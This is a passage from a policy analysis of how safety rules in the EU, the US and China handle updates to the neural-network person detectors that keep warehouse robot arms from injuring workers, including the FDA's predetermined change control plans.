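The conflict is much harder to resolve if the detector's output determines when the arm may keep moving. Suppose the old weights missed 40 of 10,000 people in the test images and the new ones miss 30. The new weights may detect 22 of the 40 people that the old ones missed but miss 12 that the old ones detected. If those 12 are all people on ladders, the update has made the robot more dangerous for anyone on a ladder, even though the detector misses fewer people overall.

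As after any retraining, the developers have to repeat the tests for every hazard and every group of people. They also have to check the compiled version of the model, its response time and the score above which it counts a detection as a person. Running the old and new versions on the same images helps, since reviewers can look at every person that only one version detected.

Evidence from operation is harder to carry over to a new version. A fleet of 100 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, collects 150,000 hours in three months. If the manufacturer replaces the weights every quarter, even a record with no failures supports only a claim of less than one failure in 50,000 hours for each version. The PL d limit is 20 times stricter. The manufacturer could count some of the earlier hours if it had good evidence that the versions behave alike, but it would have little reason to install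 a version that behaves almost identically.

A better arrangement is to run the new weights alongside the certified ones, with only the certified ones controlling the robot. Engineers can meanwhile collect cases in which the two versions produce different outputs.

A planned update from the robot's manufacturer is not a substantial modification, even if it replaces every weight in the detector. If frozen models count as self-evolving, the notified body still has to approve the change. If they do not, and the detector is built into the robot, the manufacturer alone decides whether the new detector is good enough. An integrator that retrains the detector on pictures of its own warehouse cannot rely on the exemption for planned updates, because the manufacturer did not plan that change. If the retrained detector is worse and the site needs an extra light curtain connected to the safety controller,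 the integrator becomes the manufacturer.

The security problem is also worse than for the movement model. If someone discovers that a printed pattern on a jacket makes the detector overlook the person wearing it, keeping the old weights leaves workers at risk, and installing hastily retrained ones may endanger others. The manufacturer should have a safe fallback ready, such as ignoring the detector's reports that nobody is there and running the arm slowly. The warehouse loses some output for a few weeks, but nobody has to choose between keeping a known vulnerability and installing an untested model.

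### Advance approval of planned changes

US regulators already have a method for this problem in medicine. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, this "predetermined change control plan" should have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

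A plan for the example robot's person detector might permit retraining on new images from the certified aisles, with the same cameras and the same type of network. Each new version would have to respond within the same time and miss no more people than the last version in any group, including people who are crouching, on ladders or in wheelchairs. Moving the cameras or letting the detector override the laser scanners would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment.

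The EU definition of a substantial modification also exempts changes that the manufacturer planned, but nobody outside the company necessarily checks the plan. The FDA reviews such plans before the first update, which is a much better safeguard. The AI Act similarly requires no new assessment when a model that keeps learning after the sale changes in ways that the provider defined in advance and that were part of the first assessment. The Commission could add this rule to the Machinery Regulation through the delegated act and extend it to frozen models that manufacturers periodically replace.

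Advance approval becomes less reliable as the number of updates grows. If developers test every version on the same hidden images, they gradually learn which changes improve results on those images, and some versions will pass by luck. The plan should therefore require fresh test data for each release, a record of the versions that failed, and a limit on how far the detector may drift from the one the assessor first examined. It should also let the assessor suspend the plan if near misses increase.

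### Workplace robots in the United States and two models in Beijing

The FDA's method does not apply to warehouse robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplace safety, has traditionally covered robots through general rules on guarding machines and isolating their power, and through employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. It does not approve robots before companies sell them. The US robot safety standard, which adopts ISO 10218, is voluntary, but inspectors and courts can use it as evidence of what a careful employer should have known.

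An American warehouse can therefore install new detector weights without asking any federal safety regulator. If the robot then injures someone, OSHA may ask whether the employer recognised the danger and what it did about it. This lets companies improve their models quickly, but a bad update may not be discovered until it causes an accident. A warehouse can protect itself with a purchase contract that requires the supplier to deliver test results with every new version.

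In June 2026, Beijing approved two AI models for robots, but approving a model is different from certifying a robot that contains it. China's main approval procedure for AI models dates from 2023. It covers generative AI services for the public and concentrates on where the training data came from and whether the model produces prohibited content. If the two robot models went through this procedure, their approval gives an assessor almost no evidence about how an arm running either model would behave near a crouching worker.
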